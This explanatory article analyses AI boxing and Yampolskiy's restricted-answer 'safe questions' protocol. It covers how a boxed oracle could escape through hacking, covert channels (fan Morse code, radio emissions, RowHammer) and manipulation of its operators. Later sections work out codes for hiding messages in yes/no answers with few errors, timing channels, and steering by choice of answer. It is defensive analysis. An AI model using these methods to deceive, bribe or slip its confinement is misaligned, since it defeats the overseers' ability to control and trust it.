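# Safe questions with restricted answers: limiting what a boxed AI can tell its operators

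## Why would the answers of a boxed AI be dangerous?

AI boxing means running an AI on an isolated computer system, so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. The operators are the people who question the AI or act on its answers. Writers on AI safety mostly discuss boxing for hypothetical AIs whose goals nobody can yet vouch for, and which match people at nearly all mental work or far outdo them (usually called superintelligence). A box would let people study such a system, and perhaps use it, before they trusted it.

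In most of these discussions the boxed AI is an oracle, meaning that it is only allowed to answer questions. It has no robot arms and no internet connection. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) described an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". That exception matters because people act on the answers. An oracle may be able to persuade someone to do something it cannot do itself, such as open a door.

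In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed asking the AI only "safe questions", which people could also answer without its help, and fixing the permitted answers in advance, ideally just two of them. The case for these limits, which can seem strange for a machine that might be able to explain how to cure diseases, starts from the failure of a simpler idea, letting nothing out of the box at all.

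### Sealing the box completely

Yampolskiy was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers. In 2010 Chalmers considered the singularity, a scenario in which AIs design better AIs, which design still better ones, until they far exceed human intelligence. He suggested that if this is going to happen, it should happen first inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. People could watch the AIs there under many conditions and decide later whether to give them access to the real world. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity".

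Chalmers himself then gave up most of this idea. A completely sealed AI would be safe but of no use or interest to people, so somebody has to at least observe it, and the first observation already lets some information out. Information going in is also a problem. An AI that learns enough about human psychology, from conversation or just from human writing, could work out what to show its observers so that they let it out. Chalmers concluded that a virtual world would almost certainly fail to hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, though he still thought the approach was worth using on earlier and weaker systems. Yampolskiy had a similarly modest aim, a more secure arrangement that might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

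*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) gives two reasons to prefer an oracle to an AI that acts in the world directly, even though the oracle's answers still leave the box. First, physical escape is much harder for an AI without a factory or a robot to work with, though it could still talk its way out. Second, a safe oracle should be easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and utilitarians would each want an autonomous AI to pursue different ends, but all of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. This is a decent argument that an oracle needs a shorter specification, but it leaves open how to get an AI to answer accurately, which may be the harder part.

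### The confinement problem

The other source of Yampolskiy's proposal is computer security. In the early 1970s many users shared one large computer, and a customer might give confidential data to somebody else's program. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop it from passing the data on to the program's owner. He noted that the customer would generally see no sign of a leak, whereas a program that did its job badly would at least produce wrong outputs as evidence.

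Lampson then listed the leaks he could think of. The program could keep the data and return it the next time its owner called the program. It could write the data to a file that the owner would collect later. It could also hide data in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take more drastic measures. The subtlest leak on the list uses the machine's performance. By alternating between heavy computing and reading from disk, the program can slow the whole machine in a pattern, which a second program can decode by measuring the slowdowns. The signal is noisy and slow, but with the right encoding it gets through reliably however faint it is, as long as the effect on the machine is not exactly zero.

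Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels, which nobody built for communication. He thought that forbidding the program to call any other program would work but was "quite impractical", for much the same reason that Chalmers later gave for AIs. He also described a cheaper option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry. Restricting an AI's answers applies the same idea to a legitimate channel, which the operators narrow rather than close because they need it.

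Yampolskiy extended Lampson's problem to AI. His AI confinement problem is the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement has authorised the exchange. The wording is close to Lampson's, but Lampson's customer feared that a secret would reach an accomplice on the outside, whereas the operator of a boxed AI is both the intended recipient of the message and its likely victim. Authorising a channel does not remove that danger. The authorised channel may even be the most dangerous one, since people will read it attentively and hope to learn something.

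### Three ways out

An AI could gain influence outside its box by breaking out, by signalling through a covert channel, or by using the answers it is allowed to give.

An AI could break out of its container by ordinary hacking, though it might be an unusually skilled hacker. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reviewed a public database of security flaws in the common tools that isolate software from the rest of a machine. Every major tool it covered had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested many more to come. Cutting the network connection helps, but it does not stop an AI from tampering with the monitoring systems, the test results or the hardware it runs on. This route is no longer hypothetical, since AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in 2026.

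*The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, gives the example of a covert channel in which an AI controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. Babcock and colleagues mention a stranger possibility from the speculative literature, in which an AI makes components not meant as radios emit radio signals, but they do not consider this likely. A covert channel also needs a program or person outside who can pick up the signal and act on it, which limits what an AI could achieve with a fan alone.

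Even if the other two routes are shut, the AI can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) identify this as the remaining problem with a perfectly boxed AI in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The AI could use its answers to manipulate the people around a system instead of attacking the machines, which security people call social engineering. Armstrong considered it an oracle's most dangerous tool and its fastest way to power.

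The usual argument for why an AI would try to escape is that a great many goals are easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of someone switching it off. An AI with almost any goal would then have a reason to get out of its box, even if it bore people no ill will. Babcock and colleagues base their account of the threat on this thesis but do not insist that it is true. They say that even if it is false, it still gives a sort of upper bound on how hard containment could be.

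### What fits into a page of text

An open-ended answer gives a boxed AI many ways to influence people and events outside the box. Suppose that a city's water company asks a boxed AI how to reduce leaks from its pipes and lets it reply with a few pages of prose. Most of the reply could be sound engineering. But the AI could also say that its estimates would be twice as good if it had a small network connection to get live data from the pumps. It could tell the engineer who reads the report that the valve design on page three would be worth a fortune to whoever patented it, and that more such designs are available. It could warn that the main under the hospital will burst this winter unless somebody lets it run the pressure controls, and leave the engineer to think about who would get the blame. Or it could supply a control program for the valves that works well for a year and then does something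 else, in a way that nobody at the company has the skill to spot.

A boxed AI could use its answers to persuade, bribe or threaten its operators, or to give them advice with hidden effects. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, list promises of wealth and power to whoever frees the AI, and claims that only the AI can prevent some catastrophe. In one of their examples, an AI predicts a disaster, waits for it to happen, and then points out that it could have prevented it from outside the box. Armstrong adds that good motives don't protect an operator, because an AI can offer an altruist a world without hunger or disease. He also describes a slower danger that requires no trickery, in which people come to depend on the oracle so heavily that they no longer dare to turn it off.

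The case for this danger rests on argument, since nobody has watched a superintelligence try to talk its way out of a box. When Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote, there was little evidence beyond some role-playing games between people. They concede that they do not know how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, or what precautions operators would take, so they assume the worst. In their model, an oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output on the list would eventually lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward then picks that output, whatever the question was. The model assumes that such an output exists, so it cannot be evidence that one does. They defend this pessimism by arguing that a design which is safe against the worst oracle is also safe against weaker ones. That seems right, though such a design may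 give up more usefulness than a real system would have required.

The assumption is easier to grant when the list is long, and with free text it is very long. Using only the 26 letters and the space, there are 27 to the power of 2,000 possible pages of 2,000 characters, a number with more than 2,800 digits. Nearly all of these pages are gibberish, but no committee could check even the readable ones in advance and remove those that would do harm.

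### Counting in bits

Suppose the water company instead asks which of four districts its repair crew should inspect first, and the AI may reply only with "north", "south", "east" or "west". The AI can't fit a bribe or a control program into one of those words.

The standard unit for the amount of information in a reply is the bit. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. If the AI picks one of four equally likely districts for the crew, its reply carries 2 bits. The first bit narrows the choice to two districts, and the second picks one of them. In general, a choice among m equally likely options carries log2(m) bits, the number of times one has to double 1 to reach m. Eight options make 3 bits and 1,024 options make 10. When some options are likelier than others, a reply carries less than this on average.

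By the same formula, the page of 2,000 characters could carry up to about 9,500 bits (2,000 × log2 27, or roughly 2,000 × 4.75). Readable English would carry much less, but still hundreds of times more than the name of a district. Armstrong and O'Rourke take the restriction to its limit with an oracle that is asked a single question and may answer only yes or no. They think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. They have no proof of this judgement, but a person can make it about two words, which would be impossible for every possible page.

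The bit count covers only the reply itself. If the AI can break out of its container, it doesn't need to persuade anybody, and the length of the answer list makes no difference. Anyone who relies on restricted answers therefore assumes that someone else has secured the machine. The AI can also send information through covert channels that the count misses. For example, an AI that chooses one of four districts and also the minute at which its reply appears is sending more than 2 bits.

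This is why the literature treats restricted answers as one precaution to combine with others. Some of these limit what the AI can do. Armstrong's examples include physical isolation (he goes as far as a cage in a concrete bunker with explosives around it) and a reset after each run, which makes it harder for the AI to pursue a plan across many questions. Lampson had already set a similar rule that a confined program must not keep anything from one call to the next. Other precautions work on the AI's motivation, so that it has no reason to do harm. Armstrong expected more from research on motivation than from further work on boxes, because fully solving motivation would solve the whole problem. Still others try to catch an AI that misbehaves, for instance by checking a random sample of its answers. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary way to test AIs safely while people develop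 something more robust. Armstrong estimated that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would take considerably longer to mount a successful social engineering attack, but he did not think it would be harmless. Over enough questions it could still pass a secret message, and it could influence people by its choice of answers.

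## What makes a question safe?

Yampolskiy ranked the ways of communicating with a boxed AI in a hierarchy of security levels, from unrestricted conversation to no communication at all. He recommended a level in between, where operators ask only safe questions, meaning questions that people could answer without the AI's help.

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. The scientist could develop and test either one without an AI, but each would take about three years of hard work, and both seem equally likely to succeed. So the scientist asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy argued that a right answer saves three years, and that after a wrong answer the scientist turns to the other candidate and people still get the cure, three years later.

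The definition alone would allow some bad questions. A trained chemist can work out how to make a nerve agent without any AI, and a good speechwriter could compose a plea for the AI's release. People could answer both questions unaided, but no sensible operator would put either to a boxed AI. Under Yampolskiy's protocol, a question should therefore also have two possible answers that look equally likely, so that the reply fits in one bit, and a group of experts can review each question to make sure it is safe.

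### What the conditions are for

Requiring that people could find the answer themselves prevents the AI from giving them one they cannot understand. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. They cite a warning by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension, which its operators could only accept or reject. The scientist with two cures, by contrast, understands both options before he asks and could test them to settle the matter. Yampolskiy compares the AI in this role to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test.

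The word "could" is vague, though. The definition covers a question that might take one scientist three years to answer, and also one that might take a whole profession three centuries. Including the longer questions makes the AI more useful because it saves more work, but it also weakens the safeguard, because nobody will do three centuries of work to check the AI's answer.

People also have to remain able to answer the questions themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that gives medical advice to doctors. If the medical community gets used to acting automatically on its recommendations, individual doctors may find them increasingly difficult to challenge. Similarly, if scientists leave a whole class of decisions to the AI for twenty years, they may forget how to make them, and the same questions would stop being safe.

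Yampolskiy considers the cancer question safe partly because its two possible answers are equally likely. They are equally likely only as far as the scientist knows, and the AI may be certain of the answer. Equal odds most plausibly matter because they keep the AI from overruling evidence that people already have. If the evidence strongly favoured one cure and the AI named the other, the scientist would have to ignore either the AI or the evidence.

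Limiting the reply to one bit makes it hard for the AI to hide additional messages in it. If the AI used that bit to signal to an accomplice, it could not also use it to answer the question, so the answer would be no better than a guess.

Expert review is meant to catch badly built questions. A specialist might notice that one option is more dangerous than it looks, that a forgotten experiment already favours the other, or that the wording is so loose that both answers would be true. The review only works if people write the whole answer list themselves before they involve the AI. If the AI suggested the candidate cures, it would again be writing free text, and making it choose between two of its own suggestions would restrict it very little.

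### How much a wrong answer costs

Adding some numbers to Yampolskiy's example shows how much depends on the AI's answer. Suppose that exactly one of the two candidates works, that the scientist can test only one at a time, and that each test takes three years and gives a clear result. A scientist who tosses a coin is equally likely to wait three years or six, so the expected wait is 4.5 years. A right answer from the AI makes the wait three years and a wrong one makes it six, so the answer can shorten or lengthen the expected wait by 1.5 years.

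The same calculation shows why equal odds make a question safer: the more the evidence favours one option, the less an honest AI can add and the more damage a dishonest one can do. Suppose the evidence already gives one cure a 90% chance of being right. A scientist who follows the evidence expects to wait 3.3 years (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6). Following an AI that always named the right cure would shorten the expected wait by 0.3 years, while following one that always named the wrong cure would lengthen it by 2.7 years.

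A longer list increases the time a right answer saves, but not the time a wrong answer loses. With n candidates in random order, the one that works comes on average at position (n + 1)/2, so the expected wait is 1.5(n + 1) years. A right answer cuts this to 3 years, saving 1.5(n − 1) years. After a wrong answer, the scientist has lost 3 years and still has n − 1 candidates to try in random order, which takes another 1.5n years on average. The total is 3 + 1.5n years, which is 1.5 years longer than the expected wait without an answer.

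| Candidates | Random order | AI names the right one | AI names a wrong one, once | AI names a wrong one every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 16.5 years | 3 years | 18 years | 30 years |

The last column is for a scientist who goes back to the AI after every failure. This lets the AI control the whole order of testing and leave the working cure until last. With ten candidates, the search then takes 13.5 years longer than it would by chance, which is exactly the time a right first answer would have saved. Naming one candidate out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, while giving a complete order of ten takes about 21.8. If the AI knows which cure works, the extra bits don't help the scientist, since a right first answer ends the search. So under these assumptions the scientist should ask once and,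 if the answer fails, continue testing without the AI.

If a fallible AI names the right one of n candidates with probability p, the expected saving is 1.5(pn − 1) years, which is positive whenever the AI does better than chance. For example, an AI that picks correctly from ten candidates 30% of the time would save 3 years on average. This formula only works if the AI's mistakes are accidental, because an AI that can choose when to be wrong has no fixed p.

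More ordinary questions can be measured this way too. The water company from the earlier example, with four districts and one bad leak, might need a week to inspect each district. On average, a wrong answer then adds half a week to the search, and a right one saves a week and a half. People can also find the leak without the AI, so this is close to an ideal safe question.

### Does the AI's help leave the outcome unchanged?

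Yampolskiy claimed that asking the AI "will only speed up progress but in no way change the outcome". This is true if the outcome means only that a cure exists at some point, but people who have cancer now would care when. A coin toss causes the longest delay half the time, while a hostile AI that knows which cure works can cause it every time. A wrong answer would therefore delay the cure 1.5 years longer than a coin toss would on average, which comes to 150,000 lives if the cure would save 100,000 a year.

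Testing an option can also do harm. Suppose that candidate A is an ordinary drug and candidate B is a live virus that attacks tumours and has some chance of spreading from patients to other people. A scientist who tosses a coin to decide which to test first will test B in three cases out of four, since he avoids it only if A comes first and works. An AI that always names the right cure would lower this to one case in two. If the AI always named B, B would be tested every time, and nobody would have a reason to suspect anything because B would turn out to be the cure half the time.

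Another problem arises if both cures work, contrary to the assumption that exactly one does. The AI's one-bit answer could then decide which medicine people use for decades. The scientist would have a cure after three years whichever he tried first, so by the same arithmetic the answer would be worth nothing. But the search may well end with the first success, as hospitals learn to use that cure, factories make it, and funders lose interest in the other. The choice matters to patients if, for example, A is a single injection and B is a drug they must take for life and buy from one supplier.

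Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the argument a little more cautiously. They say the AI is "effectively" not changing the final outcome, because the researcher could in principle find the better treatment himself. But a researcher who already has a working cure may never compare it with the alternatives. The claim seems right for questions where people would find the best option anyway and the timing matters little, such as which district to inspect first, but cancer research is a poor example of this.

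### Every option has to be acceptable

In each of these cases, the answer list included an option that people would regret taking, or would regret taking first. The conditions allow such options, since two cures can be equally likely to work even if one would do far more harm if it failed. A question is therefore safe only if the operators would also accept the consequences of every option on the list, whatever the AI's reason for choosing it.

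The condition has to be this strict because an AI, unlike a coin, can deliberately choose the worst answer. Suppose that each option on a list has some value to the operators, which they may not know. On average, tossing a coin gives them the mean of these values. A well-informed AI would choose the option with the highest value if it were honest and the lowest if it were hostile. Operators who are happy to toss a coin have judged only that the average is good enough. Before asking an untrusted AI, they also need to judge that the lowest value is good enough. If it is, the AI's motives no longer matter for that one answer, which is a large gain because motives are hard to establish.

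Operators can sometimes repair a question that fails this test. They could take the virus off the list, or test it in a sealed laboratory until they would accept the AI choosing it. They could commit in advance to testing both cures even if the first one works. If the delay is unacceptable, they could pay for two teams to test both at once, and would then no longer need to ask the question.

Other questions can't be made safe by rewording them. "Is it safe to release this AI?" needs only a one-bit answer, yes or no, and the people asking might even think the two equally likely. The question is still unsafe because a false "yes" could be a catastrophe.

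Reviewers should also look for options that benefit the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an oracle might want more computing power to answer more accurately, and might bias its answers to get it. Suppose a laboratory asks whether to spend a grant on more processors for the AI or on a second microscope. Both purchases look harmless, but the AI may have a reason to prefer the processors that is unrelated to the laboratory's needs.

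This condition rules out many questions, including many of those people most want help with. The number of useful questions that remain is a separate problem.

### The rest of the protocol

Yampolskiy's protocol also calls for unintelligent programs to handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction with the AI, with no option to release it. Presumably, an AI cannot bribe or frighten a program too simple to understand bribes or threats. With only two permitted answers, the program that handles replies could be a few lines long. It would pass on the AI's output only if it was exactly "A" or "B", and otherwise pass on nothing.

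This protects the AI's guards better than it protects the scientist, who still reads the answer and acts on it. Simple programs can also have bugs, although a few lines of code are much easier to check than a whole isolation system.

Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), an excerpt from press coverage of AI confinement, describes how the AI's computer might be set up. The AI would run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which would limit its access to the hardware and keep it from sending Morse code with the cooling fan. The real computer would have no internet connection. As a last resort, researchers could throttle the processor to slow the AI's thinking.

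Yampolskiy believed that his communication protocol was "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI had a full description of it. Cryptographers also assume that an opponent knows how their system works, which is sensible here because the AI may have read papers on how to contain it. But his security claim can only mean that nothing leaks beyond the answer itself. Even without a leak, a one-bit answer can delay a cure by three years or send a dangerous virus to trial.

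In a later essay for general readers, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement of AI unlikely and hopes only that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which considers AI control more broadly, he writes that some types of control are probably possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. He adds that nobody yet knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable.

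The survey with Sotala is similarly restrained. It describes a near consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. It still counts confinement among the most promising medium-term approaches, and suggests that cheap, ready-made confinement software might help a team that built an AGI unexpectedly and had spent little on security. The danger is that such a team would install the software and think it had done enough.

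The cancer example needs an AI that knows more about the two cures than the scientists who developed them, but confinement is most likely to hold for an AI that is not far ahead of people. An AI could meet both conditions if it were brilliant at medicine but mediocre at breaking out of computers and at predicting people. How much time the protocol can gain depends in large part on whether an AI would have such uneven abilities, and for how long.

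### Lists that people can read and programs they cannot predict

Reviewers can read a whole list of answers before anyone asks the question. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a proof that no comparable check is possible for computer programs in general. The proof concerns a machine that runs a program on an input that may be as complex as the state of the world. The machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. This strategy needs a checker that can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would be harmful.

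Alfonseca and colleagues show that no such checker can exist. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve this for every program and input. If somebody had built the checker, they could take any program T and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so checking whether it is harmful would also determine whether T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

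Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and has at least one operation available that harms humans. Engineers can still prove that some programs behave properly, as they do for train scheduling, by restricting the programs and their inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world. In practice, the best they hope for is a checker with a very small but never zero error rate.

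An answer list gets around the proof by restricting what comes out of the machine instead of what runs inside it. The operators do not have to predict R. However complicated R is, the few lines of code that handle its replies will pass on only "A", "B" or nothing, and engineers can verify code that simple. If every option is acceptable, the permitted replies also exclude the harmful operation that the proof relies on. The reply is only one way out, though, and the AI could still attack its container.

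This certainty makes the AI less useful to its operators. Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, must allow every harmless action, but an answer list blocks nearly all of them along with the harmful ones. A strategy that may block too much is far easier to build, and the extreme version is to switch the machine off. Alfonseca and colleagues also mention Yampolskiy's yes-or-no answers as a potential way to reduce social engineering.

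Their result is more troubling for the plan to study an AI in its box and release it once experts are satisfied, because the experts would have to reach a verdict on R itself. Here they quote Yampolskiy's own rule that nobody should ever let an AI out of the box "regardless of circumstances".

The proof also leaves open whether people can judge the options correctly. Two options allow only four combinations of verdicts, and one of them must be right, so no theorem about programs in general rules out a correct review. But the reviewers have to find the right combination. The answer "test B first" is easy to read, but its consequences depend on biology that nobody has studied yet, on how carefully the hospitals run the trial, and on what other laboratories do with the results. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists traps among the dangers of an oracle's answers, and even a short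 list of options can contain a trap that the reviewers included by mistake. An AI that understood the virus better than they did could choose the option they had misjudged.

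## How much can a restricted answer still carry or steer?

A boxed AI limited to a fixed list of answers can still send a hidden message by using a series of answers as a code. It can also steer, which means influencing events through its choice of permitted answer, without hiding any message. Limiting the number of bits works well against messages but much less well against steering. Figures below without a named source are original calculations, not measurements of any AI.

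### What each format can carry

If an AI answers N questions by choosing each answer from a list of m options, its answers carry at most N × log2(m) bits. This limit depends on the number of options, not their length. If the operators write two long essays and let the AI choose between them, its choice carries at most one bit.

Suppose a foundation asks a boxed AI about ten research projects it might fund. The format of the reply makes a large difference:

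| What the AI may do | Possible replies | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Name one project | 10 | 3.3 |
| Name the best three, in order | 720 | 9.5 |
| Approve or reject each project | 1,024 | 10 |
| Rank all ten | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Give each a probability to two decimals | about 10^20 | 66.6 |

A foundation that can fund only one project should ask for one name. A full ranking would let the AI send another 18 bits that the foundation doesn't need.

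A probability given to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, and so carries up to 6.7 bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that letting an oracle give three significant figures of a probability increases the risk, though the operators may then need fewer follow-up questions. A probability to three decimals carries about 10 bits, while a choice of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries about 1.6. By this rough measure, asking for the probability lets out less information only if it replaces more than six of the simpler questions.

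A hundred yes/no answers carry up to 100 bits. That is about twelve characters at the usual 8 bits per character, or 21 if the AI uses only the 26 letters and the space, which is just enough for "Look under the server". But somebody has to be looking for the message and know the code, and an AI that used all its answers this way would get about half of the questions wrong.

A boxed AI could hide a short message in its answers with very few mistakes. With three yes/no answers, for example, the receiver can check whether answers 1 and 3 match and whether answers 2 and 3 match, which gives 2 bits. Changing answer 1 flips only the first result, changing answer 2 flips only the second, and changing answer 3 flips both. So whatever the correct answers are, the AI can send any 2-bit message by getting at most one of them wrong. A longer version of this code uses 127 answers to send 7 bits, enough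 for any number from 0 to 127, again with at most one mistake. The AI would look very accurate, since it would get at least 126 of the 127 answers right.

The AI can use this code only if it knows the other answers when it decides which one to spoil. Resetting the AI after every question therefore makes the code much harder to use.

### Timing, spelling and silence

All these counts assume that nothing else about the reply can vary. Suppose the AI may answer yes or no at any time within 64 seconds, and someone records the second when it replies. That makes 2 × 64 = 128 possible replies, so each one carries 7 bits instead of 1. A hundred answers carry 700 bits, enough for 147 letters and spaces instead of 21. With a clock accurate to a thousandth of a second, each reply would carry about 17 bits.

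Small freedoms in wording have the same effect. If the program that handles replies accepts "yes", "Yes", "YES" and "yes." and forwards whatever the AI typed, with the same freedom for "no", every reply carries two extra bits. An AI that may also stay silent on a yes/no question has three options, so a hundred questions give it up to 158 bits.

Operators can close these gaps, but the fixes have drawbacks. To remove the timing signal, a separate device with its own clock could hold every answer and release it exactly ten minutes after the question, so easy questions would take as long as hard ones. The operators would also have to decide what the device does if the AI has not finished by then. If the device stays silent, the AI can use silence as an extra answer. If it gives a random answer instead, the reply again carries at most one bit, but the operators will sometimes act on a random answer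 without knowing it.

With a fixed format, the AI can't pass information through its spelling, because the program prints its own copy of "A" or "B" and discards what the AI typed. This also prevents the AI from attaching a useful warning, such as that drug A reacts badly with a common painkiller. Forbidding refusals also loses useful information, since the AI must then choose even if both options are wrong, and the operators can't tell a confident answer from a guess. They can add "undetermined" to the answer list if they count it as one of the possible answers.

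In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to an AI's outputs to remove hidden messages. This makes sense for pictures, where a slight blur hardly matters to the viewer, but it is a poor trade-off for yes/no answers. If the program reverses one answer in ten at random, each answer can still carry about 0.53 bits, so with a good error-correcting code a long series of answers keeps more than half its capacity. An honest and perfectly accurate AI would also appear to be wrong a tenth of the time.

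The guidelines also mention a small number of yes/no questions whose answers the system securely shuffles before output. Shuffling would scramble any message that depends on the order of the answers. If nobody could match the answers to the questions, an AI answering a hundred questions would control only the number of yeses, which carries 6.7 bits. But the operators have to match each answer to its question to use it, and anyone who can do that can restore the original order.

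### Is the protocol verifiably secure?

None of these remedies affects signals that bypass the reply. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) points out that an AI could adjust its computation to shape the graph of its power use, which a technician might look at for unrelated reasons. The paper also says a container should stop an AI from reading deleted files in a disk's free space and from storing information that persists between tests. Either could let one run of the AI pass information to the next, which would undo the reset.

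A computer without a network connection can still send signals by radio. Babcock's slides on AI containers cite GSMem, a 2015 demonstration in which a program on such a computer accessed its memory in a pattern that caused radio interference, which a reprogrammed mobile phone picked up. Shielding against such emissions exists, but it is mainly military equipment. Keeping phones out of the room would be cheaper, but it would work only if everyone remembered to do it.

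This matters for Yampolskiy's claim that his protocol is verifiably secure against leaks. He published it in 2012, three years before GSMem, so nobody checking a boxed computer then would have known to look for that attack. Lampson's list of leaks had the same weakness, since he could not show that it was complete.

A commenter on *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a forum discussion, is more hopeful and imagines model-checking the AI's hardware and software, which means proving mechanically that their design lets only the answers leave the box. The commenter considers this difficult but not obviously impossible. Such a proof would be a great improvement on trusting the container, but it would cover only what the model of the machine includes. In an attack called RowHammer, for example, a program reads two rows of memory repeatedly until bits flip in the row between them. Attackers have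 used it to corrupt memory from a web browser's programming language, which had no instruction for doing so. A proof that assumed the memory worked to specification would have missed this attack.

Engineers can therefore verify the small program that passes on the replies, and with it how many bits the authorised channel carries. For the rest of the machine, they can test for known leaks and make unknown ones harder to exploit. "Verifiably secure" fairly describes the program but is too strong for the whole arrangement. The 2017 guidelines, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, still list the information-theoretic limits of secure communication as something to explore.

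The protocol may still be good enough against messages, since a few stray bits give an AI very little room to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues (2016) write that asking only a small number of multiple-choice questions is an effective way to stop an AI from convincing people to release it, but that this makes the AI much less useful.

### Steering without a message

A one-bit answer can't contain an argument or a bribe, but it can decide which of two research projects gets funded. Twenty yes/no answers carry 20 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word such as "help". If people act on each answer, those same 20 bits select one of 1,048,576 combinations of actions.

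*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes a related argument about Lampson's confined program, which can leak a customer's data to the program's owner through the bill. The customer can cap the leak at the capacity of each bill times the number of bills. An ordinary program doesn't favor one fragment of the data over another, so a small leak will usually do little harm. But even with only one bit, a program that reasons about its owner's interests could reveal the most damaging fact in the file, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program and the owner don't need to agree beforehand on which fact the bit will reveal if the choice is obvious to both.

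According to Schroeder de Witt, a cap on bits limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not act strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact available contains. The note's argument is theoretical, but it cites recent experiments in which language models hid simple messages in their text or settled on common conventions without discussing them.

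Safe questions seem to fail all three conditions. A boxed AI dangerous enough to need the protocol may well act strategically. The operators provide the shared knowledge themselves, because both sides know from the question exactly what "yes" will lead to. If the two answers are equally likely, the useful answer carries a full bit, so a channel too narrow to carry a harmful choice would also be too narrow to carry a helpful one.

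The cap still gives one guarantee against steering. Suppose that replacing the AI's answers with coin tosses would lead to some disaster with probability p. The k yes/no answers can form 2^k sequences, and coin tosses make them all equally likely. At worst, the AI knows which sequences, if any, lead to the disaster and picks one. The chance that at least one such sequence exists is at most the sum of each sequence's chance of leading to the disaster, which is 2^k × p. So the AI can raise the risk from p to at most 2^k × p, provided that people react to its answers as they would to the same answers from a coin.

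With a single answer, the AI can therefore at most double the risk. If random answers would cause a disaster one time in a million, one malicious answer would raise that to at most two in a million. This is a strong guarantee, but every ten answers weaken it about a thousandfold. After ten answers the limit is roughly one in a thousand, and after twenty the guarantee is gone. If anybody reacted to the timing of the answers, six uncounted bits of timing would weaken it by another factor of 64 for each answer.

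A guarantee that the AI can at most double the risk of harm from a coin toss also gives little protection when that risk is already high. In Yampolskiy's cancer example, a coin toss has a 50% chance of causing the longest delay, so doubling the risk makes that delay certain.

An AI can also steer without giving a false answer. In a small simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that investors and customers react to an oracle's published profit forecasts. A company ends up with 70% of the profit it would have made without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. If it would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it makes 7.8. The oracle would have to predict 10.5 for its published forecast to be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That accurate forecast would raise the company's profit by 75%.

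The same can happen with a short answer list. If an AI names the stock that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and prove the AI right. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the AI can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They prefer questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the AI answers. Asking where a water main is leaking meets this condition, because the leak stays in the same place whatever the AI says. Asking which research project is most promising may not, because the chosen project gets the money and perhaps the best staff.

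Even when answering questions of fact, an AI could nudge people in a consistent direction over many years. Its answers would contain no hidden messages, so searching for them would not reveal the influence.

### When acceptable answers combine

Since a cap on bits does so little to prevent steering, the operators depend mostly on the rule that every option must be acceptable. The rule works well if the consequences of different answers stay separate. Twenty wrong answers about unrelated leaks, at half a week each, would waste about ten weeks of the water company's time, which is annoying but not a disaster.

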